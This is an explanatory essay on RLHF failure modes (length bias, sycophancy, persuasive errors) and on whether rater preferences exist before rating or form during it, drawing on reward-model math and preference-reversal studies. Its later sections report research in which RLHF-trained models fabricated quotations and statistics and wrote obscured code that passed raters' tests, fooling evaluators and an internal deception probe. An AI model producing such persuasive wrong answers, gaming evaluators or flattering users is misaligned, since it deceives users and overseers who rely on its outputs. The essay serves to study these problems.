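# Length bias, sycophancy and persuasive errors in RLHF: do they miss preferences raters hold, or exploit preferences formed while rating?

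## How rater approval becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people approve of. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity or tone, which nobody has managed to define by a rule but which people can often recognise when comparing two answers. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one part of a longer training process. As Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Many teams also use another AI model to make some or all of the comparisons that people used to make.

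Models trained on human approval tend to show three faults. Length bias occurs when raters, or the reward models that imitate them, score longer answers higher regardless of content. Sycophancy is agreement, validation or flattery beyond what the facts or the situation justify. Persuasive errors are wrong answers so fluent or confident that a rater mistakes them for correct ones. Each is an exploit, meaning a feature that training amplifies because it raises approval, or the score that stands in for approval, without a corresponding improvement by some other standard.

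The further standard is hard to identify. The obvious candidate is the rater's real preference, which assumes the rater had one before being asked. Psychologists have long found that people often form a preference while answering. Whether that matters here depends on how the training works and which step goes wrong.

### From a comparison to a score

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3 shortly before ChatGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. These demonstrations, covering about 13,000 prompts, were used to teach GPT-3 to respond to instructions. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers written by the models, which gave between 6 and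 36 pairwise choices per ranking.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices. The reward model is a language model with its final layer changed so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

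Ouyang and colleagues also asked the contractors to judge responses by what they inferred each prompt's writer had wanted, and acknowledged that these inferences could be wrong. While collecting training data, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers really cared about. InstructGPT was therefore trained on approval given under one set of instructions, and the same people could have chosen differently under another.

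To get from choices to numbers, reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices by this formula:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A score of 4 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt, and does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

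Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. Reducing the average penalty moves the model's predicted probabilities towards the rates at which raters chose each answer. If raters pick A three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

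Lambert notes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each item has a latent strength, which the observed choices reflect with some noise. Fitting the model requires only that a single scale can reproduce the choice rates, so it would fail if raters favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. Raters who all made up their minds on the spot, and all leaned towards the answer with more headings, would produce usable scores, so a good fit is no evidence that anyone held a preference beforehand.

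Optimization can make a model almost always do what raters only slightly prefer. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2. The language model is rewarded for scoring highly and gains nothing extra by reproducing the raters' 55 to 45 split. A penalty for drifting from the model that existed before this stage limits how far it shifts toward longer answers. At the optimum of reward minus penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the two answers started out equally likely, the longer one ends up with a probability of about 88% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.05.

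### Score, approval and considered judgment

Suppose someone asks for the deadline for appealing a tax assessment. Answer A is long, confident and neatly laid out, but gives the wrong date. Answer B gives the right date in two sentences. Three things could favour A or B.

Two answers, A and B, can be compared by reward score, approval or considered judgment. The reward score is the number the reward model gives each answer. Approval is the choice a rater makes with both answers on the screen and perhaps a few minutes to decide. Considered judgment is what the same person would say after more time, with better information, after learning how things turned out, or after hearing an argument. The reward model may score A higher although most raters would pick B. Or a rater may pick A, then miss a deadline and wish they had picked B.

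A reward model's score differs from raters' approval because the model predicts that approval imperfectly. The InstructGPT reward models matched the choices of the contractors on whose data they trained 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors outside that group 69.6% of the time. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and no single score can match the choices of two people who disagree. The greater danger is that, as the language model changes, it produces more answers unlike those the raters saw, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Lambert gives the example of a language model that repeats rare words because some quirk in the reward model's training makes them score well, which can happen even if no rater ever liked such answers.

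An error of this kind is a modelling error, whether raters hold firm, lifelong views about answers or form their preferences while rating. In either case, there is a fact about how often raters under these conditions would choose A, and the reward model can mispredict it. Researchers can test for this by showing the new answers to fresh raters, with the same instructions and interface, and comparing their choices with the predicted rates. Any difference is an error in the reward model, which new comparisons can correct.

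Predicting approval more accurately cannot close the gap between approval and considered judgment. Even a perfect reward model, which predicted every choice of every rater, would give the wrong tax date the higher score because raters preferred it. Calling this gap an error assumes that the later judgment has some authority over the earlier one, perhaps because it shows what the person wanted all along. That assumption is open to dispute in a way that a reward model's accuracy is not.

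The three exploits differ in whether they work through the rater or the reward model. Persuasive errors, in the sense used here, work on the rater directly. Sycophancy can too, when people choose the answer that agrees with them. Length bias can arise either way, because raters may themselves lean towards longer answers, or a reward model may learn from moderately long good answers that longer is always better. In a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report that when OpenAI researchers experimented with InstructGPT-style training, optimized models wrote very long answers even where a short one "would be preferred". This looks like a reward model error. If raters would have chosen the short answer at the time, we can explain the failure without a theory of preference.

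### Goodhart's law and its true objective

The usual name for all of these problems is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with school exams. Marks usually track how well students understand a subject, but when students have a strong enough reason to want high marks, some will find ways to raise them, including cheating, without understanding the subject any better.

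The example works because everybody can tell marks from understanding. Showing that a measure has stopped being good requires comparing it with what it is meant to measure. Karwowski and colleagues build this comparison into their definition. They start from a true reward and a proxy that training optimizes in its place, and they define the size of the effect as the highest true reward reached during training minus the true reward at the end. The effect is therefore undefined without a true reward. More recent work on language models also relies on a true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes overoptimization as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

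Karwowski and colleagues drew both the true reward and the proxies at random for small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal square. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so the drop was common but not inevitable. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, and it is not an estimate of how often the drop occurs in chatbots.

In an account of how it measured Goodhart's law in the GPT-3 years, OpenAI treats a reward model's predictions as a proxy for goals such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. It tracks how the average true objective achieved by the model changes with the amount of optimization, expressed as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is exactly log n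 − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 4 gives about 0.6 units, and reaching 10 units takes the best of roughly 60,000. In summarization and similar tasks, OpenAI could usually reach around 10 units with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

OpenAI acknowledges that all of this assumes access to the true objective. Its account sets aside the problem that human preferences can also fail to measure what people care about.

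Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues wanted, so they replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. Ground truth in their study is "defined to be" the output of this "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and the fitted curve returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger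 reward models had a smaller β, and the gold score kept rising for longer.

This is strong evidence that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can worsen what the reward model was meant to track. It also supports the point that stable preferences offer no protection, since the gold model's scoring standard stayed fixed throughout. But the gold model had learned its scores from contractors' choices. If those contractors leaned towards long or confident answers, the gold score would carry the same lean, and a rise in the score would count as true improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture another source of overoptimization, a mismatch between labels and what people actually intend. As a mundane example, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and they describe other issues in this area as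 much more fraught philosophically.

A product in use has no gold model, so some other standard has to take its place. If that standard is the approval of fresh raters, Goodhart's law describes the modelling error between score and approval. If it is considered judgment, the law describes something closer to what critics of sycophantic chatbots have in mind, assuming that considered judgment is the true objective. The law doesn't determine which standard to use, though it may require only a named standard, not a true value.

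### Two readings of an exploit

If the reward model is accurate and raters do choose the long, flattering or falsely confident answer, there are two ways to understand what has happened.

On the prior-preference reading, the exploit goes against a preference the rater already had. The person who asked about the tax deadline wanted the right date before seeing either answer, and would have said so. Answer A won because it looked careful and the rater had no quick way to check the date. When the error comes to light, the rater switches to B without any change in values. Training has then missed a preference that already existed, because approval was an unreliable measure of it.

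Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ordinary RLHF assumes each person has a preference over the responses, the rating task captures it, and combining many ratings recovers the signal where people disagree. The paper criticizes current practice but accepts that these assumptions are reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet those conditions.

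On the construction reading, optimization exploits approval that the rater is still forming. A rater comparing a brisk reply with a warm one, both written to someone anxious about giving a talk, may never have had a view on how warm such a reply should be. Asked to choose, the rater forms a preference from whatever stands out at that moment, such as the kind opening line, the tidy list or the wording of the instructions. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, includes the rater's psychology and culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things that a reward model reduces to one number. An optimized answer supplies more of the features that tip such choices. The rater had no earlier verdict for it to hide, and may form another preference from different cues on a second look some days later.

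It is hard to show that raters already held a preference, because the evidence will mostly be their answers to more questions, and those answers could have been constructed too. Anyone who thinks raters had no settled preference has to explain why people so often feel misled when they discover that an answer was padded or flattering, and has to avoid concluding that whatever wins approval is fine. Ghafouri and colleagues help somewhat here by distinguishing a constructed preference, which still carries partial information about what a person gives weight to, from a non-attitude, which is a response from someone with no view on the matter. The dispute doesn't affect factual errors, since a wrong date fails on accuracy whatever the rater preferred.

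We can't tell which reading is right from the comparison data alone. Suppose raters choose A over B in 75% of cases. Three quarters of the raters may firmly prefer A, while the rest firmly prefer B. Or each rater may lean weakly towards A and choose it in three contexts out of four, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as a real preference that can be worth training on. Or the raters may have no preference and tend to pick whichever answer appears first, and A happened to appear first more often. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward gap between A and B, about 1.1, in all three cases.

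Technical writing on RLHF tends to leave open, without saying so, whether these errors miss preferences raters already hold or exploit preferences formed while rating. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the appeal of longer answers and of fluent but wrong ones among common sources of error in preference data. Calling this error suggests that there was a correct preference the data failed to record. In the same passage, the textbook acknowledges that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since users want different amounts of detail.

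What a developer should do depends on which reading is right. If raters already had a preference that the exploit obscured, then giving them more time, a fact-checker or a cleaner interface measures that preference better, and the results should stabilize as the procedure improves. If raters were forming the preference as they rated, each of those changes also helps determine which preference they form, so the developer needs a reason besides accuracy for choosing one procedure over another. Both may be true of the same rater, who can be certain about wanting the right date but have no view, until asked, on how many paragraphs the answer should have.

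## How raters form a judgment while comparing answers

In the earlier example, a rater has to choose between a brisk reply and a warm one. The brisk reply has more usable tips, and the warm one would do more to calm its anxious reader. The rater cares about both but has never had to decide how much usefulness to give up for comfort. Being asked which reply is "more helpful" may draw the rater's attention to the tips, while seeing panic at the start of the user's message may draw it to the comfort. The rater picks the reply that does better on whichever quality has their attention, and can give a sensible reason for the choice.

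Suppose the rater would give the brisk reply 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 4 for comfort, and the warm reply 5 and 9. If usefulness has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the brisk reply totals 4 + 4w and the warm reply 9 − 4w. The brisk reply wins if w is above 0.625, and the warm reply wins if w is below it. A rater with a stable preference brings a value of w to the task, while a rater who constructs a preference settles on w during the task and might arrive at 0.7 under one wording and 0.5 under another. That second rater would switch from the brisk reply to the warm one without changing any of the scores.

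A rater with unsettled weights can still make a stable choice. A reply that scored 9 for usefulness and 10 for comfort would beat both others whatever the value of w. This is one reason to think Ghafouri and colleagues are right to expect stable judgments between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

In *The Construction of Preference*, a review of about two decades of experiments, Slovic (1995) argues that people facing complex or unfamiliar options build their preferences "on the spot" rather than consulting a master list. In his account, they may go by the most important attribute alone, or start from a convenient number and adjust it. They may also ignore what the options have in common, discard differences that seem minor, or bring in a new consideration that supports the option they already favour. Each method makes a hard decision easier, and the choice can depend on which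 one a person uses.

### One person, two rankings

The evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes largely from asking the same people the same question in two ways. If someone already prefers one option to another, equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking, which is called procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* that this principle can fail badly.

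They asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between bets in pairs. In one pair, the "P bet" offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Over six such pairs, they chose the P bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on it only 12% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 of the students put the higher price on the $ bet.

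Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The $4 bet, with its 99% chance of winning, needs almost no adjustment, while the $16 bet needs a lot. On average, the students priced the $ bets $3.56 above their expected value and the P bets 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number, so the size of the prize influences them less. Later experiments that Slovic reviews support this account. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

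The students' reversals are hard to explain as mistakes in reporting one stable ranking. If mistakes were equally likely in choosing and in pricing, reversals would be equally common in both directions. Instead, students chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Mistakes could produce this imbalance only if students had chosen almost at random and priced carefully. But 65% of them never described a preference as "slight", and students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for money and went through every choice and price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still reversed in the predicted direction in 32% of cases, and in the other direction in 5%.

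The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found preference reversals after controlling for them. Slovic recounts that other researchers eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters in RLHF rarely judge the same pair twice, and they face no noticeable penalty for inconsistency.

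Choosing between options can itself distort the preferences people express. Slovic describes an experiment with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the most important or noticeable attribute carries more weight when people are telling options apart than when they are making them equal. RLHF usually asks raters to tell two answers apart, so its data may overweight the most prominent difference between them.

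### Changing the format, the screen or the question

Chatbot answers, unlike bets, have no known odds or payoffs, so the effect might not carry over to them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to testing this directly. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and took 720 conversations, each with two possible responses, from a dataset Anthropic had collected for RLHF. The annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, where they could state no preference. They had to judge quality, which the instructions did not define.

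An annotator's ratings of two responses matched that annotator's direct choice between them in 60% of cases. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in only one of the two formats, and counting ties as compatible with any verdict raises the agreement to 88%. In the remaining 12%, the ratings favoured one response and the direct choice favoured the other. Two different annotators who both judged in pairs agreed 59% of the time, so a change of format altered one person's verdicts almost as often as two people disagreed.

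Some of that disturbance is probably noise. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have anyone repeat the task in the same format, so the 12% includes any reversals that would have occurred without a change of format. They also found that annotators strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The finding gives that conclusion less support than it seems to, because with only two annotators per item, one careless judgment can make an item seem ambiguous, and careless judgments would fall on different items each time.

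In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had better control over what their participants cared about, because they taught it to them. Participants learned a driving game on a grid in which each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. They then compared pairs of short drives. They could reasonably judge a drive by the points it collected or by how far its moves fell short of the best possible play. These methods can favor different drives, for instance when one vehicle picks up coins and another heads efficiently for a goal it has not yet reached.

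Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each drive's points total, another saw its shortfall from best play, and a control group saw neither. Although nobody told participants to use these figures, their choices shifted towards whichever one they saw. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and the groups moved towards different standards, so the display can't simply have saved participants the arithmetic needed to apply a standard they all shared.

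Changing only the question had weaker effects. When the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", choices moved slightly towards the points total. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" produced no statistically reliable shift towards the other standard. Each version had only nine participants, and someone with stable views could answer the questions differently because they mean different things. The same objection applies to any change in rating instructions, including InstructGPT's switch from putting helpfulness first to putting truthfulness first. Different answers are evidence of construction only if the people asking intended the questions to measure the same preference.

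### Identical items, different scores

The simplest check on whether someone has a stable view is to ask the same question again. The political scientist Philip Converse did this with voters, and reported in 1964 that on several issues people's answers months apart were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. The term non-attitude comes from this work.

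Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people used the same range to score how harmful prompts were. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

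The PluriHarms figure needs some care because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap in the scores might be correct. The three pairs they considered equivalent give a fairer test. For these, a person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, though the requests differed mainly in their technical wording.

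PRISM also allows a stricter test, because some people had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with a gap of 15 points or more, and the average gap was 35. They sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
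| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The reply about Kanye West is a good example of how raters can form a preference while rating, because a reader could see it as balanced or evasive, and either would be a fair reason for a score. By contrast, the researchers could not think of any preference that would explain the scores for "Hello".

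The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent cases, not among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the inconsistent cases, and acknowledge that they cannot tell from these how common non-attitudes are among consistent ones. They coded cases partly by type of content, which helps explain why they classified all 18 inconsistent cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Both datasets consist of single scores, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers. A person who scores both answers 20 points higher on a better day would look inconsistent here but make the same choice.

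Inattention could explain many of these cases. Somebody who scores "Hello" at 10 and later at 100 may be clicking through, and the researchers attribute the 47 for a repeated prompt to careless reading. But they note that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and type of content. Inattention therefore cannot be the complete explanation, though it may still explain a particular case. For the greeting, it is at least as plausible as a missing attitude, and the data would look the same either way.

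If inconsistency were random error around a stable value, it should not favour either end of the scale. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that errors cancel out. But it may simply be that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering for consistency would favour severe raters whether or not their views were firmer.

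### Variation as a weak preference

Economists commonly use random utility models to explain why people choose differently on different occasions. In these models, an option's value to a person is a fixed part, u, plus a random part that changes each time they consider it, and the person chooses the option with the higher total at that moment. With a common assumption about how the random parts vary, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models already use, with u in place of the score r. On this view, a rater who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the inconsistency is not an error.

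Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading only where the choice rate doesn't change with irrelevant details such as wording or order. Suppose raters choose the warm reply over the brisk one 90% of the time when the instructions mention the user's feelings, and 40% of the time when they mention practical use. The corresponding reward gaps are 2.2 in favour of the warm reply and 0.4 against it. If half the comparisons used each version of the instructions, the combined data would show a 65% preference for the warm reply and a gap of 0.6. That gap depends on the share of comparisons that used each version, which the developer chose. Raters with a weak but stable preference, who chose the warm reply 65% of the time under both versions, would give the same combined result.

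The bets from 1971 pose this problem, and allowing for randomness does not remove it. The students' choices fit a model in which the two bets are worth about the same, but their prices fit one in which the $ bet is worth much more. A random utility model can fit both only if it gives each bet one value for choosing and another for selling, which means that the value depends partly on how the question is asked.

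Some raters may have non-attitudes, meaning they have no view on which answer is better. If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half flip a coin, A wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.8. This weakens the signal without changing its direction. But raters without a view may rely on some visible feature instead of guessing at random. If that feature is position on the screen, showing the answers in random order cancels out the effect. If it is length, randomizing the order doesn't help, because length doesn't depend on position, and the reward model learns to favour length from people who had no opinion about it.

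### Raters who did not notice a swap

Researchers can also probe a preference by testing whether people recognize their own choice. In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had turned down and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many explained in detail a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

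*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from the Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed a response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one the person had rejected. Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

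The design doesn't show that 91% of these choices had no preference behind them, because participants could miss a swap by forgetting which of two unfamiliar passages they had picked. The page displayed one response with no label, and the other was no longer visible. Someone can firmly prefer accurate answers and still forget which paragraph about Venus seemed more accurate. A test of the preference would show both responses again and ask for a second choice. Participants also had to write something before they could continue, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if they explicitly said that this was not the response they had chosen. Nine people who never objected later described the manipulation in a questionnaire, so some participants had noticed something without saying so at the time.

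The reasons people wrote are more informative than the detection rate. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason matched the content of the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases it matched the response swapped in, and in 71 it was too vague to trace, as in "Good response. I like it". When the swap went undetected and the reason could be traced to one response, 62% of the reasons still reflected the original choice. These participants had evidently responded to something in that text and remembered it. This shows that many of the choices had some basis, but not that participants held the preference before the task, since a person can also remember a judgment formed a minute earlier.

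The 42 reasons that matched the swapped response show that people can produce a fluent, specific justification from whatever text is in front of them. So when developers ask raters to explain their choices, a good explanation doesn't confirm that a real preference lies behind the choice. Language models sorted the reasons and Wu checked the results by hand, so the exact counts are less certain than the pattern.

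Wu argues that the result threatens training data because nobody corrects an undetected swap. But ordinary annotation platforms don't swap choices, and they record each choice before any explanation. The result directly threatens only claims about what a choice reveals, although Wu also cites experiments in which swapped choices influenced later ones. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs must have been close, and a rater who barely favours one response has little reason to object when shown the other.

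### Tasks that leave the most room

Raters have more room to construct a preference when two answers are close in quality than when one is clearly better, particularly if each answer is better in a different way. A shift in attention won't change the choice if one answer is better in every way the rater cares about, but a small shift can be enough when the rater is choosing between a warm answer and a useful one, or a complete answer and a short one. The PRISM cases fit this pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 13 of the 18 inconsistencies on subjective, value-laden or creative material to construction, against one of 26 on pleasantries and factual questions, though they relied on content type to make these attributions, which guarantees part of the difference.

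Vague criteria leave raters more to decide while they compare answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who always reads the word the same way can pass every consistency test while judging a quality the developer didn't mean. A rater who has never thought about what the word covers has to decide while comparing, and may settle on whichever quality differs most between the two answers.

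Close pairs probably also become more common as models improve. Early in development, a rater might compare a sensible answer with a confused one. Two answers from a capable model are more likely to be correct, relevant and readable, and they often differ mainly in length, tone, layout or how far they agree with the user. Raters are less likely to have decided how much these features matter before they start rating than they are for other features.

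Raters have much less room to form new preferences about factual accuracy while comparing answers. They already want the correct tax date, for example, but they have to infer which date is correct from how each answer looks.

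## Persuasive answers that are wrong

Raters rely on signs of care, such as a reference to the relevant rule, a worked calculation or a confident tone. This makes sense because these signs usually accompany correct answers. But once training rewards raters' approval, a language model can earn more of it either by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers look more like right ones.

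Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the rate at which raters approve correct answers, and f the rate at which they approve wrong ones, known as the false positive rate. Overall approval is then:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 77.5% with no gain in accuracy. The model would have to be right 75% of the time to reach 77.5% through accuracy alone, which may be much harder. The change also weakens the incentive to be right. An extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval in proportion to the gap between the two approval rates, so the gain falls from half a point to a quarter of a point. If raters approved right and wrong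 answers equally often, greater accuracy would not raise approval at all.

RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers without anyone intending it. Training tends to remove the errors that raters notice, because only those lower the model's reward. Over many rounds, the remaining errors are increasingly ones that raters can't see.

### Reading and programming against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to show directly, with human raters, that RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers. They tracked the automatic score, the approval of hurried raters, and an "oracle reward", which is whether the answer is correct. A model that exploits only the automatic score does limited harm, because people can reject its output. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether an exploit learned against an automatic score would also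 work on people the model had never encountered.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled which answers were correct. The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read both the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

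The programming task used algorithmic problems from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's official tests (34 on average). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how students checked code in a pilot study. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. Verdicts from different students correlated with each other at 0.63. The students'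 verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

In all three settings, approval rose while correctness barely changed:

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
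| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the first setting, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Reading raters used their full three minutes for both models, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings. Wen and colleagues also paid raters more for accuracy, with $3 for a correct reading judgment against $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program.

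### How the errors escaped notice

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's argument sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. Raters caught this easily. After training, its arguments consistently supported the wrong answer, and their fallacies were harder to spot. For example, the untrained model answered a question about the effects of moving money to open-access journals with some general reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model answered it with invented quotations that gave precise figures for the benefit to the British economy, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

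In programming, the students checked answers by reading the code and running tests, and training made both less reliable. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let raters find the mistake. The trained model also avoided lines that crash on unusual inputs, which experienced programmers tend to look for first.

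A model can give persuasive wrong answers without internally representing that they are wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that searches a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Perhaps their model had no such signs to find, since a model can earn full reward for passing two easy tests without representing whether its program would pass the other 32.

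### When training rewarded correct answers

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with the oracle reward, which gave reward only when the reading model chose the correct answer or the programming model's code passed all the official tests. Correctness rose in both tasks, but when raters judged a random 160 of the 250 questions, approval rose only slightly or fell.

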